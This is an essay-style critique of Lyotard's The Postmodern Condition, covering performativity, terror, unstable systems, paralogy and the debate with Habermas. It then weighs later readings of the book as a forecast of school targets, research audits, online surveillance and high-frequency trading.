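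Lyotard also argues, on page 16, that a self-regulating machine corrects its behaviour but not its goal. A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the heating on and off to maintain that temperature, but no temperature reading can show that 20 degrees is wrong for a wine cellar. Engineers could add a device that adjusts the setting, but they would have to give that device a goal too. Lyotard asks how anyone could guarantee that maximizing performance is always the best goal for a society, and adds that its members are competent to discuss the question. The argument works only against someone who thinks the goal is built into the system and needs no defence, so a systems theorist who admits that people choose the goal can accept all of it.

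Lyotard credits the efficiency criterion with several "advantages", though he puts the word in quotation marks (p. 62). The criterion excludes metaphysics and fables, replaces talk of essences with calculations of how things interact, and makes people responsible for the rules they argue by as well as for their statements. He even lists its severity towards the needy as an advantage from the system's point of view. Most of these are virtues of careful accounting, and a ministry could have them while treating efficiency as one consideration among others.

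### Terror

Lyotard defines terror as the efficiency gained by eliminating, or threatening to eliminate, a player from a shared language game (p. 63). The player falls silent or consents without having lost the argument. He writes that decision makers who identify with the system tell everyone else to adapt their aspirations to its ends, "or else". By this definition, a historian whose department closes because it earns too little has suffered terror, since nobody has shown that the historian's work was wrong.

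Lyotard says that scientists have ignored or repressed countless new ideas from their colleagues, sometimes for decades, because the ideas upset accepted positions. He calls this behaviour terrorist too. He defends science by saying that its institutions are then acting like ordinary centres of power. This defence is a little too convenient, because scientists also resist new ideas for scientific reasons, and some of those ideas are bad.

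The definition of terror is also too broad. Any committee with a limited budget turns applicants away, and if that counts as terror, the word no longer identifies an abuse. Lyotard needs to distinguish a historian who loses a grant because other historians find the evidence thin from one who loses it because the work fails a test from outside the game, such as whether it brings in revenue.

Lyotard drew that line more clearly in *The Differend*. Lovasz (2025), in *Jean-François Lyotard's Anti-Humanist Agonistics*, quotes his definition of a differend as a conflict that nobody can settle fairly "for lack of a rule of judgment applicable to both arguments". The typical wrong occurs when the parties settle the conflict in one side's language, which cannot express the other side's injury. For example, a railway company might offer a village compensation, at a fixed rate per hectare, for a hill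 where the villagers bury their dead. Even if the offer is generous and correctly calculated, it doesn't account for the loss the villagers complain of. This version keeps what is valuable in the idea of terror without requiring a threat.

### Unstable systems

Maximizing the ratio of output to input requires predicting the output, and in chapter 13 Lyotard argues that such prediction assumes a stable system, whose behaviour follows a smooth curve with a definite slope at every point (p. 54). He then collects results from mathematics and physics that he thinks cast doubt on this assumption.

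Gödel's theorem comes up again here as a model of how a science can examine its own rules. It may well be such a model, but it does not make a factory's output any less predictable.

The physicist Léon Brillouin's argument is more relevant, because it concerns the energy needed to obtain information. A complete description of a system would take at least as much energy as the system consumes, so perfect control would lower the performance it was supposed to raise (p. 55). Lyotard recalls a story by Jorge Luis Borges in which an empire ruins itself by making a perfectly accurate map, and he thinks bureaucracies stifle what they control for the same reason. This is a good argument against perfect control, but very few managers need perfect control. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without tracking a single molecule, and Luhmann's systems survive by filtering out most of what happens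 around them.

Lyotard next borrows an example from the physicist Jean Perrin. The density of air in a small sphere varies irregularly, and it varies more as the sphere shrinks. For a gas, the size of the variation depends roughly on the number of molecules, N:

relative variation ≈ 1 ÷ √N

Air at ground level holds about 25 million molecules per cubic micron. A sphere with a volume of a hundredth of a cubic micron therefore holds about 250,000, and its density varies by about 1/500. The figure on page 56 is 1/5, which is a hundred times too large. It would be right for a cube a hundredth of a micron wide, which holds about 25 molecules, so somebody may have confused a width with a volume. The example doesn't matter to engineers because, by the same formula, the variation in a litre of air is less than one part in a hundred billion.

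Lyotard anticipates the objection that such problems concern only the very small. He cites Benoit Mandelbrot's work on fractals, shapes that remain jagged however closely one looks. One example is the coast of Brittany, and Koch's curve is a simplified model. To draw the curve, one replaces the middle third of a line with two sides of an equilateral triangle, then does the same to every new segment. Each step produces four times as many segments, each a third as long, so the total length grows by a factor of 4/3 each time, without limit. The finished curve has no slope at any point, but the construction follows a strict rule, so anyone can predict that after ten steps the curve will be (4/3)¹⁰, or about 17.8, times as long as the original line. Mandelbrot's work therefore doesn't show that such systems are unpredictable.

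René Thom's catastrophe theory, a mathematics of sudden change, supports Lyotard's argument better. His example is a dog that is becoming both angrier and more frightened (p. 59). Anger alone leads to attack and fear alone to flight, but when both are high the dog may switch abruptly from one to the other, even though both emotions have changed only gradually. A manager who speeds up a production line by one percent a month might gain one percent in output each time, until the workers walk out. Past ratios are a poor guide near such a threshold. This gives planners a reason to be cautious, but Thom's equation also describes where the jumps can occur, so it is hardly a case against prediction in general.

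From this Lyotard concludes that postmodern science is "theorizing its own evolution as discontinuous, catastrophic, nonrectifiable, and paradoxical" (p. 60). The American philosopher Richard Rorty, in *Habermas and Lyotard on Post-Modernity* (1984), replied that one can't infer the aim of science from the topics that currently interest scientists. The physicists Alan Sokal and Jean Bricmont made a similar complaint in *Fashionable Nonsense* (1997 in French). They thought Lyotard had conflated several distant branches of mathematics and physics, and had confused discontinuous functions within a theory with a discontinuous history of science. They were right on both counts, and the fact that scientists study discontinuity does not show that science itself develops discontinuously.

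Lyotard later became scornful of the book. According to the historian Perry Anderson's *The Origins of Postmodernity* (1998), he admitted that his knowledge of the science was "less than limited", that he had made stories up and that he had referred to books he hadn't read. He called the report a parody and "simply the worst of all my books". Luhmann remembered Lyotard telling him at a meeting, more mildly, that it was not among his best. Lyotard's regret matters for chapter 13, which relies heavily on scientific authorities, though it doesn't refute the argument.

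Lyotard's claim on page 61 that systems theory has "no scientific basis whatsoever" therefore fails. His arguments about the different tests of truth and justice, about the machine's goal and about terror don't depend on chapter 13. They would apply even if planners could predict every output exactly. They would matter more in that case, because nobody could reject the planners' programme as unworkable.

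### Paralogy

Lyotard also wanted science to supply an alternative to performativity, and he calls this alternative paralogy. He distinguishes it from innovation (p. 61), which improves the system's efficiency or at least serves it, as a faster blood test might. A paralogical move changes what counts as a good move. The mathematicians who gave up Euclid's parallel postulate, for instance, asked their colleagues to accept geometries that the old rules excluded. People may not recognize the importance of a paralogical move until later, and one kind of move often turns into the other.

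On page 65, Lyotard says that a request for new rules can be justified only if it will generate ideas, meaning new statements. Taken alone, this is a poor standard, since a conspiracy theory can generate new statements for years. It is also close to the standard he attacks, because both measure output. But on page 64 he also requires an argument and proof before a statement is worth retaining. That condition makes paralogy far more plausible, and it looks like ordinary science at its most inventive, but it also brings back the expense of proof.

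Rorty objects to treating such moves as the purpose of science. In his view, "piling paralogy on paralogy" is no more the goal of science than constant revolution is the goal of politics. Thomas Kuhn had described science as alternating between long periods of normal work and occasional revolutions, and Lyotard's examples don't show that the revolutions are its purpose. Rorty also thinks Lyotard mistook a change in the philosophy of science for a change in science. Philosophers had discovered that scientists never worked the way they were described in textbooks, and Lyotard concluded that scientists had recently begun to work differently.

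For society, Lyotard proposes that agreement on rules should be local, meaning that the present players make it and can cancel it (p. 66). He sees a trend toward this in the temporary contracts that were replacing permanent institutions in work, family life and politics. He admits that these contracts also suit the system, because they are flexible and cheap, but says we should be happy with this ambiguity, since any "pure" alternative would end up resembling the system it replaced. An employee on a one-year contract may disagree, because the right to cancel is worth more to the side that can more easily do without the other.

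### The quarrel with Habermas

Habermas had answered Luhmann differently. He held that a norm is legitimate if the people it affects could accept it in open discussion, where only the better argument counts. Lyotard writes of this position that "The cause is good, but the argument is not" (p. 66). He thinks Habermas wrongly assumes that all speakers could agree on rules valid for every language game, and that dialogue aims at consensus. He traces both assumptions to the old story of humanity freeing itself.

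The complaint about universal rules is partly unfair. Habermas didn't want science, morality and art to follow the same rules. Rorty reports that he praised modern culture for keeping them apart, through what Max Weber called its "stubborn differentiation of value-spheres". But Habermas thought rational discussion could test claims about what people ought to do much as it tests claims about facts. Lyotard, who follows Kant in separating knowledge from action, disagreed.

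Lyotard bases his view of the aim of dialogue on his account of science, in which consensus is only a passing state and paralogy is the goal. Even if he were right about science, it wouldn't follow that other discussions have the same goal. Tenants who meet about a leaking roof, for example, want to agree on a repair.

Habermas thought critics need at least one standard that power has not corrupted. Otherwise they can't distinguish a true consensus from a false one, or a better argument from one that merely persuades its audience. This matters particularly if officials can shape people's aspirations, because contented citizens might then agree to anything. Rorty discusses the happy slaves in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*. He thinks no theory of communication could free them, since they would interpret it in line with the desires they already have. He also thinks we can't prove that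 we are not such slaves ourselves. He sides with Lyotard in wanting no more metanarratives and with Habermas in valuing communication and solidarity. He credits these to trade unions, cheap newspapers and a wider franchise more than to philosophy.

Later readers made the dispute cruder. *From consensus to dissensus and back again* (2014) argues that Lyotard attacked only a couple of Habermas's ideas, and that Lyotard's followers turned this into a blanket dismissal. Jay (2019), in *Habermas and Postmodernism*, finds it ironic that critics turned Habermas, a passionate defender of democratic consensus, into a "terrorist" of reason. Lyotard's own use of the word "terror" probably encouraged them, but Habermas asks for everyone's free agreement, which is hardly a threat to exclude anyone.

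In a 1984 rejoinder, the political theorist Seyla Benhabib argued that Lyotard cannot criticize performativity without ranking some kind of discourse above the rest, which he cannot do if all language games are on a par. He can partly answer this by accepting efficiency in business, where he lists performativity as the normal language (page 17), and objecting only to its rule over everything else. But that objection still depends on a rule that applies to all games, namely that none may rule the others.

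The ban on terror raises the same difficulty. Lovibond points out in *Feminism and Postmodernism* that Lyotard prizes innovation and does not treat existing practices as sacrosanct. In *Just Gaming*, Lyotard also resists the idea that whatever a group agrees on is right for that group. Suppose every member of a village council agrees to bar newcomers from speaking. The agreement is local, and the present players made it and can cancel it whenever they like. Lyotard would have to condemn it as terror, and he would be right, but he would be applying a rule that the council never accepted and can't revoke. He could admit one such rule without accepting the rest of Habermas's theory, but he doesn't do so in *The Postmodern Condition*.

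## Readings of the argument as a forecast of metrics and algorithms

On page 14 of *The Postmodern Condition*, Lyotard writes that machines are taking over regulation from administrators and will take over more of it. He thinks the central question will increasingly be who has access to the information they store. He expects access to remain with experts, and power with a mixed class of decision makers that includes company heads, senior officials and the leaders of unions and churches.

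On page 67, Lyotard returns to computers and describes two possible outcomes. They could become the "dream" instrument for controlling the market and knowledge, guided by performativity alone, which he says would inevitably involve terror. Or they could give groups debating their own rules the information they usually lack. He calls the way to achieve the better outcome "quite simple" in principle: "give the public free access to the memory and data banks".

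Later readers have recognized school targets, research audits, online advertising and automated trading in these passages. Some of these comparisons are loose, because almost any institution that counts things looks a little like the one Lyotard described. He forecast more specifically that one measure, output over input, would govern, that machines would apply it, and that people would drop whatever it could not measure, under the rule "be operational (that is, commensurable) or disappear" (p. xxiv). Comparisons that meet these conditions are better evidence of his foresight.

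### Technoscience and capitalism

In essays from the early 1980s, Lyotard began to use the word "technoscience" for the fusion of science and technology, in which claims to knowledge now served "the best possible performance". Simons thinks Lyotard took the word from Gilbert Hottois, the Belgian philosopher who popularized it. Some writers use it to mean that science has always depended on instruments, and others to mean that science has recently become something new. Simons thinks Lyotard can combine the two views by holding that the drive for performance was always there, but that the grand narratives restrained it until people stopped believing them.

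Simons relies on this when he argues, against the philosophers James Williams and Peter Gratton, that Lyotard's attack on performativity was more than an attack on capitalism. His best evidence is a line from *The Inhuman* (1988), a collection of Lyotard's lectures, where Lyotard calls capital "the effect, observable on the earth, of a cosmic process of complexification". Williams and Gratton could answer with another line Simons quotes, from the essays on technoscience, where Lyotard says he had struggled against "capitalism's regime of pseudorationality and performativity".

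Simons is probably right about the later books, but performativity understood as a cosmic process is of little use as a forecast. A galaxy can become more complex without anyone comparing its output with its input, and a process that began with the first stars would have continued whatever happened to universities after 1979. A simpler reason not to equate performativity with capitalism is that Soviet planners set output targets for factories that had no private owners, and British governments set them for state schools that made no profit.

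### Targets and inspection in schools

The British sociologist Stephen Ball (2000), in *Performativities and Fabrications in the Education Economy*, defines performativity as a mode of regulation that uses "judgements, comparisons and displays" to control and change people. He starts from Lyotard but says his use of the word "moves beyond" the ratio of output to input. His better-known 2003 article, "The teacher's soul and the terrors of performativity", keeps most of this definition but adds rewards and sanctions and leaves out a phrase crediting Lyotard with the idea of a system of terror. Winn quotes the later version in *Performativity and the peculiar commodity of labour power*.

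Ball argues that inspections, appraisals and targets change who teachers are as well as what they do. He draws on policy analysis, his own experience and teachers' accounts of inspection from a 1998 book by Jeffrey and Woods. One teacher, Diane, had meant not to "play the game" for the inspectors, but she played it anyway and lost respect for herself. Another, Cloe, changed her curriculum after criticism of her school's test results, and the next year she got the second-best results in her local authority. She said this was because she had "acted like a function machine".

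Ball uses "fabrication" to mean the picture of itself that a school prepares for inspectors. The picture shields the school from scrutiny, but the staff then have to live up to it. Ball says he isn't trying to offer proof. The accounts show what an inspection can do to a conscientious teacher, but not how many teachers reacted as Diane did.

This fits Lyotard's forecast only in part. Cloe presumably gave up some things that the tests didn't count. But Ball's teachers suffer from too many measures, and they never know which one will matter next. People also do most of the judging. Ball admits he did some himself, as chair of a committee that called in colleagues who might publish too little for the national Research Assessment Exercise.

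He is closest to Lyotard on how much effort control takes. He quotes the educationist John Elliott, who says that gathering the information for perfect control "consumes so much energy" that much less remains for improvement. This is Brillouin's argument from chapter 13 of *The Postmodern Condition*, and it works better in a school than it did in physics, because an hour of record-keeping takes an hour away from preparing lessons even if the head teacher doesn't want perfect control.

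The rest owes more to Michel Foucault, the French philosopher who wrote about prisons and surveillance. Ball (2021) says he developed the concept "with a little help from Lyotard and Foucault". He told two former teachers, Goodley and Perryman, that "terror" came from Lyotard and "soul" from Foucault (*Beyond the ‘terrors of performativity’*, 2022). By "soul" he means people's understanding of themselves, so his main claim, that targets change who teachers are, comes mostly from Foucault.

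English schools also count against Lyotard's remedy of open data banks. According to *Terror/enjoyment* (Clarke, 2013), the Education Reform Act of 1988 gave parents access to information about schools' performance so that they could choose between schools. This access helped to make schools compete over their results. Free access to data can spread a measure that nobody has discussed just as easily as it can inform a discussion of what schools are for.

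Winn objects that Ball describes how performativity feels without explaining what drives it. In Winn's Marxist explanation, employers buy labour power (the capacity to work) and profit by getting more out of it. Teachers who meet targets are acting on the same demand to get more out of labour. State schools don't sell lessons for profit, but Winn cites Glenn Rikowski's argument that education helps produce the labour power that employers later buy. If so, governments have a reason to want productive schools, but this doesn't explain some of the measures schools use.

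One such measure affected Goodley, who taught languages. An assistant head asked one of her 15-year-old students for his target grade. He knew it but was too embarrassed to say, so Goodley got a low mark in the school's quality assessment. She then made cover sheets that displayed the grades, and her students spent a lesson sticking them onto their exercise books, which had no obvious benefit for any future employer.

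Goodley nevertheless thinks that Ball makes teachers too passive, because he leaves them a choice between selling their souls and quitting, though she concedes that she left the classroom herself. She prefers the view of Dorothy Holland and colleagues that people improvise with the words and roles available to them. Lyotard might have accepted this more readily than Ball would, since Lyotard says on page 15 that nobody is "ever entirely powerless" over the messages that reach them. Perryman, who left teaching in 2002 after working in a school under an intensive inspection regime, sides more with Ball.

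Clarke thinks that terror alone can't explain why teachers go along with targets. Drawing on the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, he argues that targets also offer a kind of enjoyment that combines the hope that next year's students will all do better with the fear that they will fail and the school will close. The idea is plausible, but his argument is conceptual, with no new testimony, and Cloe seems to have taken little enjoyment in her results. Clarke doesn't cite Lyotard, but his practical advice is close to Lyotard's thinking. He says teachers should insist that "quality" has many meanings and refuse to reduce it to test scores.

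### Research assessment

Usher (2006), in *Lyotard's performance*, applies the argument to university research. He argues from concepts, without data, and draws on Ball and *The New Production of Knowledge* (1994) by Michael Gibbons and colleagues. His most useful observation is that universities once treated grants as a means of doing research but now treat outside funding as an end in itself and as the sign that the research is good.

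Usher sees performativity at work when universities count grant income as an achievement, but this is nearly the reverse of performativity as Lyotard defined it, because a grant is an input. A laboratory that gets the same results with half the money doubles its ratio of output to input, yet a university that ranks laboratories by grant income will move it down the list. Lyotard foresaw that money would influence which claims scientists could prove, but apparently not that universities would treat the money itself as an achievement.

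Usher also thinks Lyotard missed a more welcome effect of the growing number of funding sources, which was that research spread to companies, consultancies and think tanks, and scholars could study a wider range of subjects in more ways. This is a fair criticism of the book's gloomier passages, but Lyotard did write on page 53 that it "matters little" whether the groups doing imaginative research officially belong to universities.

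Usher's boldest claim is that *The Postmodern Condition* helped to bring about the condition it described. He connects Lyotard's performativity to Austin's idea of a statement that does what it says. But unlike a rector's declaration that a university is open, which takes effect when it is spoken, a book changes research policy only if its readers act on it, and Usher doesn't name any official who did.

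### Internet surveillance

Hill (2011), in *Jean-François Lyotard and the Inhumanity of Internet Surveillance*, relies mostly on Lyotard's *The Inhuman*. He prefers Lyotard to Foucault because Foucault's model of surveillance depends on sight, while companies now collect and process information. Foucault's model is a prison in which a guard might be watching any cell at any time. Hill's argument is theoretical, and he uses examples only to illustrate it.

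One example is street cameras with software that flags abnormal behaviour and may classify a foot moving back and forth as a kick. Another is Beacon, which Facebook ran from 2007 to 2009 to target advertising using people's activity on other websites, including purchases. Users complained that they couldn't tell what it collected. Lyotard's question about who has access to the machines' information applies to Beacon almost word for word.

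Online advertising comes closer to the forecast than schools or research assessment do, because machines do the sorting and advertising revenue is close to a single measure. But Hill finds that Lyotard was wrong to expect the system to abandon groups that added nothing to its performance. Companies found that they could profit from such groups by treating each one as a niche market. Hill objects that this hides inequality, because a lesbian or a black man then counts only as someone who buys certain things.

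Lyotard's remedy, free public access to data banks, looks worse here than it did in schools. He thought of data banks as "the Encyclopedia of tomorrow" (p. 51), which anyone might usefully consult. But Facebook's data bank holds its users' birthdays, interests and friendships, and opening it to the public would let people spy on one another. A workable version might make the sorting rules public but show each record only to the person it describes.

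Hill also takes from Lyotard the view that computers only apply existing rules, while people can work out a rule from unsorted cases. He borrows Stuart Sim's example that a letter with a mistake in the address will often arrive, while an email with one bounces back. This part of the argument is now outdated, because machine-learning systems derive rules from examples and can often work out the intended address from a garbled one. Hill's worry about who is accountable for an automated decision doesn't depend on this view.

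### Trading algorithms

Simons argues that Lyotard's idea of technoscience describes synthetic biology and data science. He uses existing case studies, including two of his own on synthetic biology, and draws on Lyotard throughout, with little from Foucault or Austin. His main example in data science is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell in fractions of a second. Traders compete on speed, and according to the sociologist Donald MacKenzie they have become so fast that the speed of light now limits them. Simons concludes that human bodies and needs are no longer the market's reference point.

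Machines apply the measure in this case, and people no longer judge individual trades. But speed is not the same as efficiency. Suppose two firms share $20 million a year in trading profits, before the cost of their connections, and each spends $1 million on connections. Each then spends another $4 million trying to be faster than the other, and neither gets ahead.

- Before the race: 20 million ÷ 2 million = 10
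- After the race: 20 million ÷ 10 million = 2

Each firm acted sensibly, since it would have lost trades to its rival by doing nothing, but the ratio for the two together fell by four-fifths. Lyotard applies his ratio to the system as a whole and says little about competition between its parts that makes the whole less efficient. High-frequency trading resembles his forecast more in its automation than in how it measures performance.

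Simons also argues, following Louise Amoore, that crashes such as the Flash Crash of 2010 come from the algorithms' normal operation, which reduces an open future to one probable outcome and is occasionally badly wrong. On this view, automated control can itself produce instability, which fits Lyotard's chapter on unstable systems better than his picture of computers as the dream instrument of control.

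In *The Master Algorithm* (2015), the computer scientist Pedro Domingos hopes for a program that could derive all knowledge from data and make people's choices for them. Simons replies that Domingos treats desires as fixed, although companies already use algorithms to change them. Changing desires in this way is close to the "quasi-apprenticeship" in wanting the right things that Lyotard rather unfairly attributed to Luhmann. The idea describes targeted advertising quite well.

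### The charge of ordinary futurology

Shalizi thinks *The Postmodern Condition* is fairly standard futurology for its time, right that computers would matter but with no hint of much that followed. The title of his review, *Comment dit-on "Alvin Toffler's The Third Wave (1980)" en français?* (drafted in 2020 and posted in 2021), likens the book to Toffler's. Toffler, like Lyotard, was a former Marxist who fitted computers into a grand historical scheme. Even Lyotard's call for open data banks reminds Shalizi of the end of John Brunner's science fiction novel *The Shockwave Rider*.

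Toffler made similar predictions, and Lyotard took much from Nora and Minc, so there is good reason not to treat Lyotard as a prophet. But he said that his hypothesis need not be original, and a forecast that many people shared can still be correct. Toffler's predictions also have no bearing on whether efficiency can justify knowledge.

Shalizi's criticism about storage is more damaging. Lyotard predicted on page 4 that people would abandon any knowledge they couldn't translate into quantities of information. Shalizi takes this to mean that computers would have to represent what the knowledge means in a form they could process, though he admits that the text is ambiguous. But computers can store a poem or a photograph as a plain sequence of characters or pixels, and search engines find it largely from patterns of words and links. Large language models go further by learning from ordinary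 prose that nobody has translated into a formal language. So very little knowledge can have disappeared because a computer couldn't store it.

People may neglect knowledge even when a computer could easily store it. Any computer could have stored Cloe's old curriculum, but she changed it because her school's test results had drawn criticism. Her critics could have compared those results just as well on paper.
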